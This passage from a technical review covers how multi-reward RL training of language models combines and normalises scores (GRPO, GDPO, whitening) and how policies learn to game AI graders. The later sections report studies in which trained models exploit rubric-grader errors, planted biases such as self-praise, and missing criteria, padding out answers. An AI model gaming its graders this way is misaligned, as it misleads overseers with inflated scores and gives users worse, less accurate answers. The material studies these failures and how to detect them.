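Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured the effect during training. They trained small Qwen models on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. One reward was the share of the model's sampled answers that agreed with a given answer, and the other was the model's confidence in the words it wrote. Both had a weight of 0.5, but confidence varied much more. When they added the raw rewards and normalised only the total, confidence contributed 10 to 20 times as much to the update as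 agreement did. When they normalised each reward first, the two contributions were similar in size. After 280 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 46.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with the first method and 67.2% with the second. Neither reward came from an AI grader, but the arithmetic is the same for any scores.

The same problem of scale had weakened the hand-set weights that Mu and colleagues used. Go and colleagues rescaled every dimension first to avoid it.

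### Scores that move together count more than once

Equalising the spread doesn't remove the effect of correlation. Take three standardised scores with equal weights, and suppose that helpfulness and politeness correlate at 0.8 while honesty is independent of both. The variance of the total is the sum of the three variances plus twice the covariance of the correlated pair:

3 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6

The covariance of the total with helpfulness is 1 for helpfulness itself plus 0.8 for politeness. With honesty, it is only 1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the total gives the correlations:

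- Helpfulness: 1.8 / √4.6 = 0.84
- Politeness: 1.8 / √4.6 = 0.84
- Honesty: 1 / √4.6 = 0.47

If all three scores were independent, each would have a correlation of 0.58 with the total. To make the total correlate equally with all three here, the developer would have to weight honesty 1.8 times as heavily as each of the other two.

An extra point of honesty adds as much to the total as an extra point of helpfulness. But a response with an extra point of helpfulness will usually have about 0.8 extra points of politeness too, so its total is about 1.8 points higher. When the policy writes several responses, the one with the highest total is therefore more likely to be the most helpful and polite than the most honest.

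The 0.8 correlation could come from the responses themselves or from a halo effect in the grader, and its effect on the weights is the same either way. In the extreme case where two of three scores are identical, a developer who thinks each dimension has a third of the weight has given two thirds to one of them.

### Adding first and normalising afterwards

GRPO, the training method that compares each response with others to the same prompt, usually does more than subtract the group's average. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

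A = (R − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here R is the weighted sum of a response's rewards and A is its advantage. With a single reward, the division keeps updates at a similar size whatever the scale of the reward. With several, it loses information, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia point out in *GDPO*. Their remedy, from January 2026, is to normalise each reward within the group before adding:

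Aₖ = (rₖ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ

The last step is to divide these advantages by their standard deviation over the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow as the developer adds rewards. Training occasionally failed to converge without this step.

Their simplest example has two responses and two equally weighted rewards, each 0 or 1. The table leaves out the last step, which scales all the advantages in a batch by the same factor.

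| Rewards of response 1 | Rewards of response 2 | Totals | Advantages, added first (GRPO) | Advantages, normalised first (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

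GRPO gives a response that earns both rewards the same advantage as one that earns a single reward, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the lead. Normalising each reward before adding them gives the response that earns both twice the advantage. In the Great Wall example, the polite but false reply leads by 0.67 points with equal weights, and the blunt correction leads by 2.4 with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After the division, the leading reply's advantage is 0.71 in both cases.

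Normalising first can still lose differences between responses. In the last row of the table, each response earns a different reward, and the advantages cancel. The same happens with three responses if they don't all earn the same reward but every total is 1. One reward's advantages are then the negatives of the other's, so at equal weights they add up to zero. Liu and colleagues write that their method would give nonzero advantages in this case, which is true of each reward separately but not of their equally weighted sum.

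A simpler way to keep totals of 1 and 2 apart is to subtract the average and skip the division. Liu and colleagues tried this, and the model never learned the required output format.

### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues' experiments used only rewards that a program can check. One task was tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request to another program. The model was rewarded for making a correct request and for using the required format. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8% average accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, averaged over five training runs. It used the correct format in 80.7% of cases with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With 3 billion parameters, GDPO's gains were smaller, at 1.7 percentage points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

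In mathematics, the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

| Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Correct | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Correct | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
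| | Over the limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Correct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but none of the trained models solved more AIME problems than it had before training. Shortening answers still reduced accuracy, but by less with GDPO. On easier sets of problems, the two methods were often within a point of each other, and GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. When models were trained to write code with three rewards, those trained with either method passed about the same share of tests, but those trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

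The best evidence that uses AI-graded dimensions comes from image captions. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) used AI graders to score each caption on three dimensions. Precision was the share of the caption's statements that were true of the image and referred to something a person could point at. Recall was the share of a reference caption's content that the caption covered. The third score measured how clear, fluent and coherent the language was. Using equal weights and a 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared normalising each score before adding them with adding the scores and then normalising their sum.

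| Model | DCScore (correct and complete) | CaptionQA (useful for answering questions) | CapArena (comparisons with other captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Scores added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Scores normalised first | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

Adding the scores first left the model worse than it was with no training. The CapArena figures are noisy, since what seems to be the same setup scored −12.0 in one experiment and −19.0 in another, but that difference is small compared with a drop to −71.8. Still, this is a single comparison on one task, and unlike most assistant replies, captions have a reference to check against.

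### What normalising each score costs

Dividing by the spread within a group also magnifies differences that don't matter. Suppose four replies are equally honest, but grader noise gives them honesty scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9. Their politeness really differs, with scores of 9, 7, 6 and 4.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty score | 7.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
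| Normalised | +1.22 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Politeness score | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Normalised | +1.20 | +0.24 | −0.24 | −1.20 |

A tenth of a point of noise in honesty now counts as much as two and a half points of politeness. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) derive the general rule that GDPO in effect divides each weight by the score's standard deviation on that prompt. This hardly matters when four responses each get a reward of 0 or 1, because the standard deviation is then either zero or between 0.50 and 0.58. It can change the weights more when scores are fractional, like those Lee and colleagues computed from a grader's token probabilities.

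Normalising can also erase the size of real differences. In a group of two, it preserves only which reply won each dimension. With weights of 0.45 for honesty, 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.25 for politeness, the raw sum favours the blunt Great Wall reply by 6.6 to 6.0, largely because it leads by six points on honesty. Normalising makes that lead the same size as the polite reply's two-point lead on helpfulness, so the polite but false reply wins with an advantage of +0.07. Larger groups preserve more of the differences.

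Dividing by the spread over the whole batch reduces both problems, because that spread is less likely to be tiny. Olaleye and colleagues do this in their method. But if the average also comes from the whole batch, as theirs does, responses to easy prompts tend to get positive advantages simply because the prompts were easy.

Normalising also doesn't guarantee that changing a weight changes behaviour. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward for the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5, hoping to make the model favour correct answers. At those weights, the share of overlong responses on AIME moved by at most 1.3 points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. They think this is because a short answer is so much easier to produce than a correct one that the model earns the length reward first at almost any weight.

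Gating, or giving the length reward only when the answer is also correct, worked better. With gating and GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, while overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight then had steadier effects. But gating also makes the rewards correlated, since a wrong answer now loses both, and GDPO does not correct for correlation.

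### Removing the correlation before adding

Whitening replaces correlated scores with new ones that are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. Many transformations do this. Bai and colleagues and Olaleye and colleagues both use the one that keeps each new score as close as possible to the score it replaces. In matrix notation it is

z = Σ^(−1/2) A

where A holds the normalised scores and Σ their correlations. With two scores A₁ and A₂ that correlate at ρ, it takes three steps:

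1. Form the sum A₁ + A₂ and the difference A₁ − A₂. These are uncorrelated, with variances of 2(1 + ρ) and 2(1 − ρ).
2. Divide the sum by √(1 + ρ) and the difference by √(1 − ρ), so that both have a variance of 2.
3. Add the two results and halve them to get z₁. Subtract the second from the first and halve to get z₂.

Now suppose the developer gives the first score a weight of a and the second a smaller weight of b. Without whitening, the total is aA₁ + bA₂. Reversing the three steps shows what this amounts to in terms of the uncorrelated scores. The total equals u₁z₁ + u₂z₂, where

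u₁ = (a + b)√(1 + ρ)/2 + (a − b)√(1 − ρ)/2

u₂ = (a + b)√(1 + ρ)/2 − (a − b)√(1 − ρ)/2

Olaleye and colleagues call these the effective weights. As the correlation rises, the second term shrinks and the two effective weights move closer together, so the score with the lower assigned weight gets more influence than the developer gave it.

With whitening, the total is az₁ + bz₂, and the chosen weights apply to the uncorrelated scores. Written in terms of the original scores, it is v₁A₁ + v₂A₂, where

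v₁ = (a + b)/(2√(1 + ρ)) + (a − b)/(2√(1 − ρ))

v₂ = (a + b)/(2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b)/(2√(1 − ρ))

The table works these out for weights of 1 and 0.3.

| Correlation | Plain sum: weights on the uncorrelated scores | Whitened sum: weights on the original scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 0.30 | 1.00 and 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 and 0.55 | 1.03 and 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.03 and 0.72 | 1.27 and −0.30 |
| 0.98 | 0.96 and 0.87 | 2.94 and −2.01 |

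For the three equally weighted scores in the earlier example, whitening raises the total's correlation with honesty from 0.47 to 0.58 and lowers its correlations with helpfulness and politeness from 0.84 to 0.77. This reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it, because the new helpfulness and politeness scores still resemble the old ones, which are correlated with each other.

### When whitening turns a reward into a penalty

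The negative numbers in the table mean that the policy earns more by getting a lower score on the lighter dimension. This happens when the second term of v₂ is larger than the first. Squaring both terms and clearing the fractions gives

(a − b)²(1 + ρ) > (a + b)²(1 − ρ)

which simplifies to

ρ > 2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening penalises the lower-weighted dimension when the two correlate above 0.55. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the limit is 0.80. If honesty and politeness were the only two dimensions, with weights of 0.6 and 0.1, whitening would penalise politeness at any correlation above 0.32. With equal weights, the limit is 1, so neither dimension can be penalised this way.

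The second of the three steps causes this. When two scores nearly always agree, their difference is small, and dividing it by √(1 − ρ) enlarges it. Because the first score has the larger weight, the enlarged difference is added to the total, and the second score is subtracted within that difference.

Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. A correct answer earned a reward with a weight of 1, and a correct answer in the requested format earned a second reward with a weight of 0.3. Early in training, nearly all correct answers were also in the right format, so the two rewards correlated at about 0.98, far above the limit of 0.55. The program that checked the answers accepted the last number in a response if it found no marked answer, so the model could drop the format and still earn the first reward. Averaged over three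 runs, the rewards changed as follows.

| Training step | Whitened: correct | Whitened: correct and formatted | GDPO: correct | GDPO: correct and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Once the model began to drop the format, the correlation fell quickly, to about 0.41 by step 50. That is below the limit, so the penalty should have ended. But whitening used a slowly moving average of past correlations, which stayed above the limit for longer.

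High correlation didn't always do this much damage. In the team's tool-calling runs with three or four rewards, the estimated correlation between the format and length rewards reached 1.000 at times, yet no run collapsed. Responses that earned any length reward received between 0.61 and about 0.76, so the policy could gain little when that reward was penalized. In the mathematics runs, by contrast, the policy could give up the whole format reward without losing accuracy.

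Olaleye and colleagues tested only rewards that a program can check, but they warn that a safety reward with a smaller weight could also end up with a negative final weight. They advise against whitening such a reward unless its final weight can't go below zero. The fixes they suggest, such as setting negative weights to zero, are untested.

### Whether whitening improves the model

Olaleye and colleagues compared their method, WAS-PO, with GRPO and GDPO on tool calling, using the same Qwen model and rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure. The other three rewards were zero unless accuracy was above zero, which caused much of the correlation between the rewards. Overlap between the four rewards accounted for an estimated 57% of the variance of their unwhitened sum.

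In the table, training reward is the weighted sum of the raw rewards, averaged over 500 steps. Held-out accuracy is the accuracy reward on 500 new prompts.

| Rewards | Training reward: GRPO | Training reward: GDPO | Training reward: WAS-PO | Held-out accuracy: GRPO | Held-out accuracy: GDPO | Held-out accuracy: WAS-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.479 | 0.474 | 0.457 |
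| Three | 1.013 | 1.089 | 1.130 | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.438 |
| Four | 1.116 | 1.257 | 1.306 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.486 |

WAS-PO earned a higher training reward than GDPO in all seven pairs of runs with three rewards and all three pairs with four. The gains did not carry over to new prompts. With three rewards, WAS-PO was slightly less accurate than GDPO, but the difference could be due to chance. With four, it was 0.03 behind, though the researchers kept scores for only two runs. GRPO, which had the lowest training reward with four rewards, did as well as any method on new prompts. Olaleye and colleagues don't recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy on new prompts.

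It isn't clear that whitening raised the training reward, because WAS-PO also normalises over the batch instead of over each prompt. The researchers separated the two changes only with two rewards. In that setting, batch normalisation without whitening scored 0.965, slightly below WAS-PO's 0.972 on the same three seeds, so whitening probably didn't cause WAS-PO's deficit against GDPO. With three or four rewards, either change could explain the gain.

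Bai and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, report better results with reward-decorrelated policy optimisation, or RDPO, which dates from May 2026. They trained on four tasks at once with a mixture of checkable and AI-graded rewards:

- Mathematics: correctness and length.
- Code: correctness and length.
- Instruction-following: a rule-based check and an AI-graded rubric.
- Writing: length, an AI-graded rubric and a reward model's overall score.

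RDPO first replaces ordinary normalisation with a version based on the order of the scores and the compressed gaps between them, so that one extreme score can't dominate a group. Then it whitens the rewards within each task and adds them with equal weights. The researchers tested each step separately on a smaller model.

| Method | IFEval (instructions) | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
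|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.6 | 59.6 | 12.9 | 30.1 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 60.2 | 13.3 | 26.1 |
| GDPO | 78.6 | 58.5 | 14.0 | 24.0 |
| GDPO with whitening | 81.3 | 60.3 | 13.8 | 25.2 |
| GDPO with the new normalisation | 81.7 | 59.7 | 12.3 | 27.5 |
| Both (RDPO) | 83.6 | 60.4 | 14.4 | 21.5 |

Whitening alone raised the instruction-following score by 2.8 points over GDPO, but the removal of double counting probably doesn't explain the gain. Three of the four tasks have only two rewards, weighted equally. The formulas for v₁ and v₂ then both give 1/√(1 + ρ), so if the two normalised rewards have the same variance, whitening shrinks the total without changing which response ranks higher. It can still change how much one task counts relative to another in the same batch. The table also has no margins of error, and creative writing got worse with every method, most of all with RDPO.

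On LongCat-Flash, Meituan's much larger model, the creative-writing score rose instead, from 70.6% before training to 82.5% with GRPO and 89.0% with RDPO. Instruction-following was slightly better with RDPO than with GRPO, and results on mathematics, knowledge and code were mixed. Bai and colleagues didn't train this model with GDPO, so there's no way to tell from its results whether whitening helped beyond separate normalisation.

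### What the developer meant by the weights

Whether correlation needs correcting at all depends on what the weights are supposed to apply to. Olaleye and colleagues say so themselves. If they apply to the raw rewards, the aim is to maximise

w₁ × (average of r₁) + … + wₙ × (average of rₙ)

and correlation plays no part in it. A developer who would give up one point of honesty for six points of politeness wants exactly that exchange in every comparison, however often the two qualities occur together. Adding the raw scores first, as GRPO does, follows this aim. GDPO departs from it by dividing by the standard deviations, and whitening departs further, to the point of penalising something the developer asked for.

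On this view, the large influence of helpfulness and politeness in the example with correlations of 0.84 and 0.47 is not a distortion, because responses that are both more helpful and more polite are better in two ways and deserve credit for both.

Olaleye and colleagues choose the other reading, in which a weight applies to the part of a reward that doesn't overlap with the other rewards. They argue that if a developer gives length a weight of 0.3, its influence shouldn't grow just because length rises with accuracy. This makes most sense when two scores largely measure the same thing.

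With AI graders, whether to whiten the scores should depend on why they are correlated. If polite replies really are more helpful, there is a good case for leaving the sum unchanged. If the grader's general impression raises both scores, the sum counts that impression twice. Whitening uses only the correlation, so it treats both cases the same, and it would leave the impression in both new scores. When two scores are near-duplicates, Olaleye and colleagues suggest merging them or leaving them unwhitened.

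None of these experiments trained a policy on separate honesty, helpfulness and politeness scores for an assistant's replies, so developers can't take the right correction for that case from their results. But they can calculate the effective weights before training. Given a few hundred prompts with several graded responses each, a short program can compute each score's spread among responses to the same prompt and the correlations between the scores. If honesty turns out to have a quarter of the influence instead of the intended 60%, as in the first table, the developer can correct the weights.

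## How training exploits grader errors and missing dimensions

Well-chosen weights don't help if a grader's scores are wrong or the list of dimensions leaves out something that matters. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the reply gets full marks. The grader made no mistake, because no criterion covered the error. If the rubric had also required the right continent and the grader had credited the reply anyway, the grader would have been at fault.

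A better grader fixes grader errors but not missing criteria. Both problems get worse in training, because training makes high-scoring responses more common. An error that affects one response in a hundred hardly matters in a single round of grading, but if it raises the score, the policy may learn to trigger it in most of its responses.

### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured grader errors and missing dimensions separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in other runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own weighted rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model.

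A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its verdicts played no part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the last check and computed

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

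| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel's majority, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench, best score of the medical run | 29.3% (step 200) | 31.9% (step 350) |
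| HealthBench, step 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

Late in training with the weak grader, most of the policy's further gains came from credit that the panel unanimously refused. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better. They also started near 39% on the medical task and climbed by about 25 points.

The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its rise. Criteria whose verdict has just changed tend to be borderline, so the grader is more likely to misjudge them even if the policy has learned nothing. The rate could also rise because real improvements run out and only borderline changes remain. But that doesn't fully explain the HealthBench results. After step 200, the policy trained with the weak grader lost about a quarter of its gain over the untrained model's score of 21.4%, while the weak grader's scores kept rising.

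The 15% to 28% under the strong grader may include mistaken rejections by the panel as well as exploitation. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, with each scoring about 80 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored only four to six points lower, yet training with it went much worse. A grader that is slightly less accurate on ordinary responses can therefore be much less reliable in training.

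Across all four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had language models sort them by cause:

- In 36.0%, the criterion asked for several things and the response supplied only some, such as two symptoms out of the required three.
- In 34.6%, the grader treated something unstated as if the response had said it, such as the required reason for a recommendation.
- In 29.4%, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim.

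The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A simple precaution against the first kind may be to split compound criteria into single ones before training, as Shen and colleagues do for other reasons.

### Meeting the criteria with a worse response

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for missing criteria by comparing responses from the medical policy trained with the strong grader to the original model's responses on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts. The panel chose the trained policy on 373 of these when it used the rubric, but chose the original model on 355 when it didn't.

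Without the rubric, the judges also rated every response from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall.

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The policy's responses became more complete but worse in nearly every other way. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and they made more factual claims, including more false ones. For a given prompt, versions of the policy that satisfied more of the criteria asking for content also wrote longer responses (a correlation of 0.53), with more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims rather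 than from each claim becoming less reliable.

The judges' instructions may have enlarged the difference. Judges were to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. Judges following that instruction will naturally mark down a policy that has learned to write long lists. Most people would probably agree with the instruction in a medical setting, but it means the overall rating isn't a neutral measure of quality.

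A stronger grader reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In the medical runs, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In the science runs, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The science run with the strong grader was the best of the four, but even there the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judges had no rubric.

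### Why rubrics reward adding more

The rubrics mostly rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear format. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that criteria of this kind had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise faults, such as false statements or invented details, had 8.6%. Even in HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the split was 76.1% to 22.5%.

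This imbalance is hard to avoid when writing a rubric. A doctor can list the six facts a good answer should include, but nobody can list every way an answer could mislead, ramble or sound too certain.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The weights heavily favored presence criteria. The first change added about 13.4 points to the reward, out of 100, and the second subtracted about 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every fault criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points, much less than it gained from the presence criteria.

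Suppose an extra sentence has a 20% chance of satisfying a criterion worth 5 points and a 10% chance of being false. Another criterion, worth 3.6 points, requires the response to contain no false statements. On average, adding the sentence gains 1 point and loses at most 0.36. After the first false statement, further ones lose no more points. A criterion that subtracts points for each error would penalize every false statement, but the grader would have to find and count them.

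### Planting a bias to see when the policy finds it

In ordinary training, nobody knows beforehand what a grader's weaknesses are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL in which they do. One grader scores the response against the rubric as usual. Another checks for a feature that has nothing to do with the task, and the reward is

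reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise by the response for itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, instruction-following and health questions. Because they recorded the two parts of the reward separately, they could see when the bonus began to rise at the expense of the rubric score.

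The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to exploit a feature sooner if, early in training, the feature was at least about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones. Self-praise was rarer in successful responses, and the policy took longest to exploit it on both tasks. A plausible reason is that training reinforces everything in a good response, including incidental features. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern, but it is worth testing further.

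Halo seems to be a dangerous kind of grader error. If a grader's honesty score rises with a friendly tone, and friendly responses also tend to be good ones, the policy will produce responses that trigger the error early and often in training.

How fast a feature spread after its discovery depended mainly on how easily the model could produce it. Qwen3-4B could follow the required format only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format spread much more slowly. The size of the bonus made little difference to the speed of spread.

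The planted bias sometimes did severe damage. Training on health questions without it raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the score from 42.8 to 36.1.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also tested whether a language model could detect the exploitation using only the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from the training records. Their best detector compared responses from early and late in training, guessed what had changed, and searched for the step where the change began. On average, its estimate was within 20 steps of the reference point. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases, because a self-congratulating response looks suspicious only when you notice that all the others do it too. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the detector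 would raise a false alarm. Another limitation is that real graders have many biases at once.

### When the reward leaves an attribute out

There is a theoretical reason to expect that omitted dimensions will suffer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a system that optimises only some of the things people care about. Their model makes four main assumptions:

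- The state of the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each.
- A shared limit applies to all of them, so that lowering one attribute frees resources for another.
- The reward depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.
- The system keeps going until the reward is as high as the limit allows.

The first theorem is that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could lower an omitted attribute further, use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one, and so raise the reward.

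That need not be a disaster, since the lowest value might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives conditions under which it is one. For any given level of overall value, the possible states that reach this level must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Then the overall value can end up below any number you name, if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough.

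Take two attributes, completeness c and accuracy a, with the limit c + a ≤ 10. Suppose the overall value is

V = 100 − 2^(5 − c) − 2^(5 − a)

so that each unit lost of either attribute doubles the harm it does. The reward is completeness alone.

| Completeness (the reward) | Accuracy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 91.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 98.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 91.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 68.0 |
| 12 | −2 | −28.0 |
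| 15 | −5 | −924.0 |

At first, the reward and the overall value rise together, because completeness is low and accuracy is high. After the second row, the reward keeps rising while the value falls. The value falls without limit unless accuracy has a minimum. If that minimum is zero, the process stops at 68.0.

The assumptions hold only partly for text. Completeness and conciseness do compete for the same space. But making a reply ruder doesn't make it more accurate, so lowering one quality doesn't always help raise another, and a policy can often improve several at once, particularly early in training. More of a quality isn't always better either, as Moskovitz and colleagues found when scores went too high. Accuracy also can't fall without limit, because a reply can't be worse than entirely false. Developers stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum, and they usually penalise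 the policy for moving far from its starting point.

The theorem therefore predicts the direction of change better than its size. The medical results fit it fairly well. Conciseness, which conflicts most directly with the rewarded content, fell furthest. Factual correctness fell by less than a point on a seven-point scale and stayed well above the bottom. Safety barely changed, perhaps because disclaimers had 8.4% of the rubric weight.

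### Whether many dimensions are harder to game than one score

If attributes that aren't scored get worse during training, scoring more dimensions should help. The policy would also have to fool the grader on many separate questions instead of one. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2025) proposes rubrics as a remedy for reward hacking in mathematics.

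Simple probability gives this idea only partial support. Suppose any judgement has a 10% chance of a weakness that the policy can exploit. With one overall score, there is a 10% chance that the entire reward is open to exploitation. With 20 equally weighted criteria whose weaknesses are independent, the chance that at least one is exploitable is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

but each is worth only 5% of the reward. The expected share of the reward that the policy can exploit is 10% in both cases. Splitting the judgement makes total failure very unlikely and some exploitation almost certain. If the criteria share a weakness, for example because the grader credits confident wording everywhere, the 20 criteria are no safer than one score. Rao and Callison-Burch found that even different graders make many of the same mistakes.

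The best evidence for the claim comes from Go and colleagues. Their 14 weighted dimensions held up better than a standard reward model when used to select responses from increasingly large sets. However, the standard model had little training data, and the study did not train a policy on either reward.

Long rubrics didn't prevent gaming in the experiments with adapting policies. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy gamed rubrics with about 26 criteria each. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an occasional check. On the medical test, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. On the science test, Claude's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Responses late in training consisted largely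 of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Criteria such as "well-organized" appear in the rubrics of many prompts, so a template that satisfies one of them earns reward on all those prompts. Extra criteria can therefore make gaming easier in rubrics like these.

Neither team trained a matching policy on one overall score from the same grader, so their results don't show that a single score would have done better. Gunjal and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward, but they used benchmark scores, which can't show how much of each reward came from exploiting the grader. Settling the question would require training both policies for the same length of time and having independent judges evaluate both throughout training without a rubric.

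### Remedies

#### Stopping in time

Exploitation tends to take over late, so a developer could stop training when real improvement ends. The training grader's score doesn't reveal when that is. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second grader. They show the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and then ask how probable it finds the same responses without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

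The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such responses unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak grader, it levelled off or reversed mid-training, while the grader's own score was still rising.

The signal does not detect missing criteria, because it measures progress only on the criteria in the rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but by then the judges without a rubric preferred the original medical model.

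#### Changing which criteria count

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried leaving out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. Within a step, all responses to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so they can still be compared fairly. The table gives Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Criteria left out | Medical, best score | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
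|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The method slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria left out, the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. Each criterion keeps its relative weight on average over many steps, so the incentive to game it remains. Random omission mainly makes that incentive less steady. Since the best scores were nearly the same in every row, a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from the method. Each condition also had only one run.

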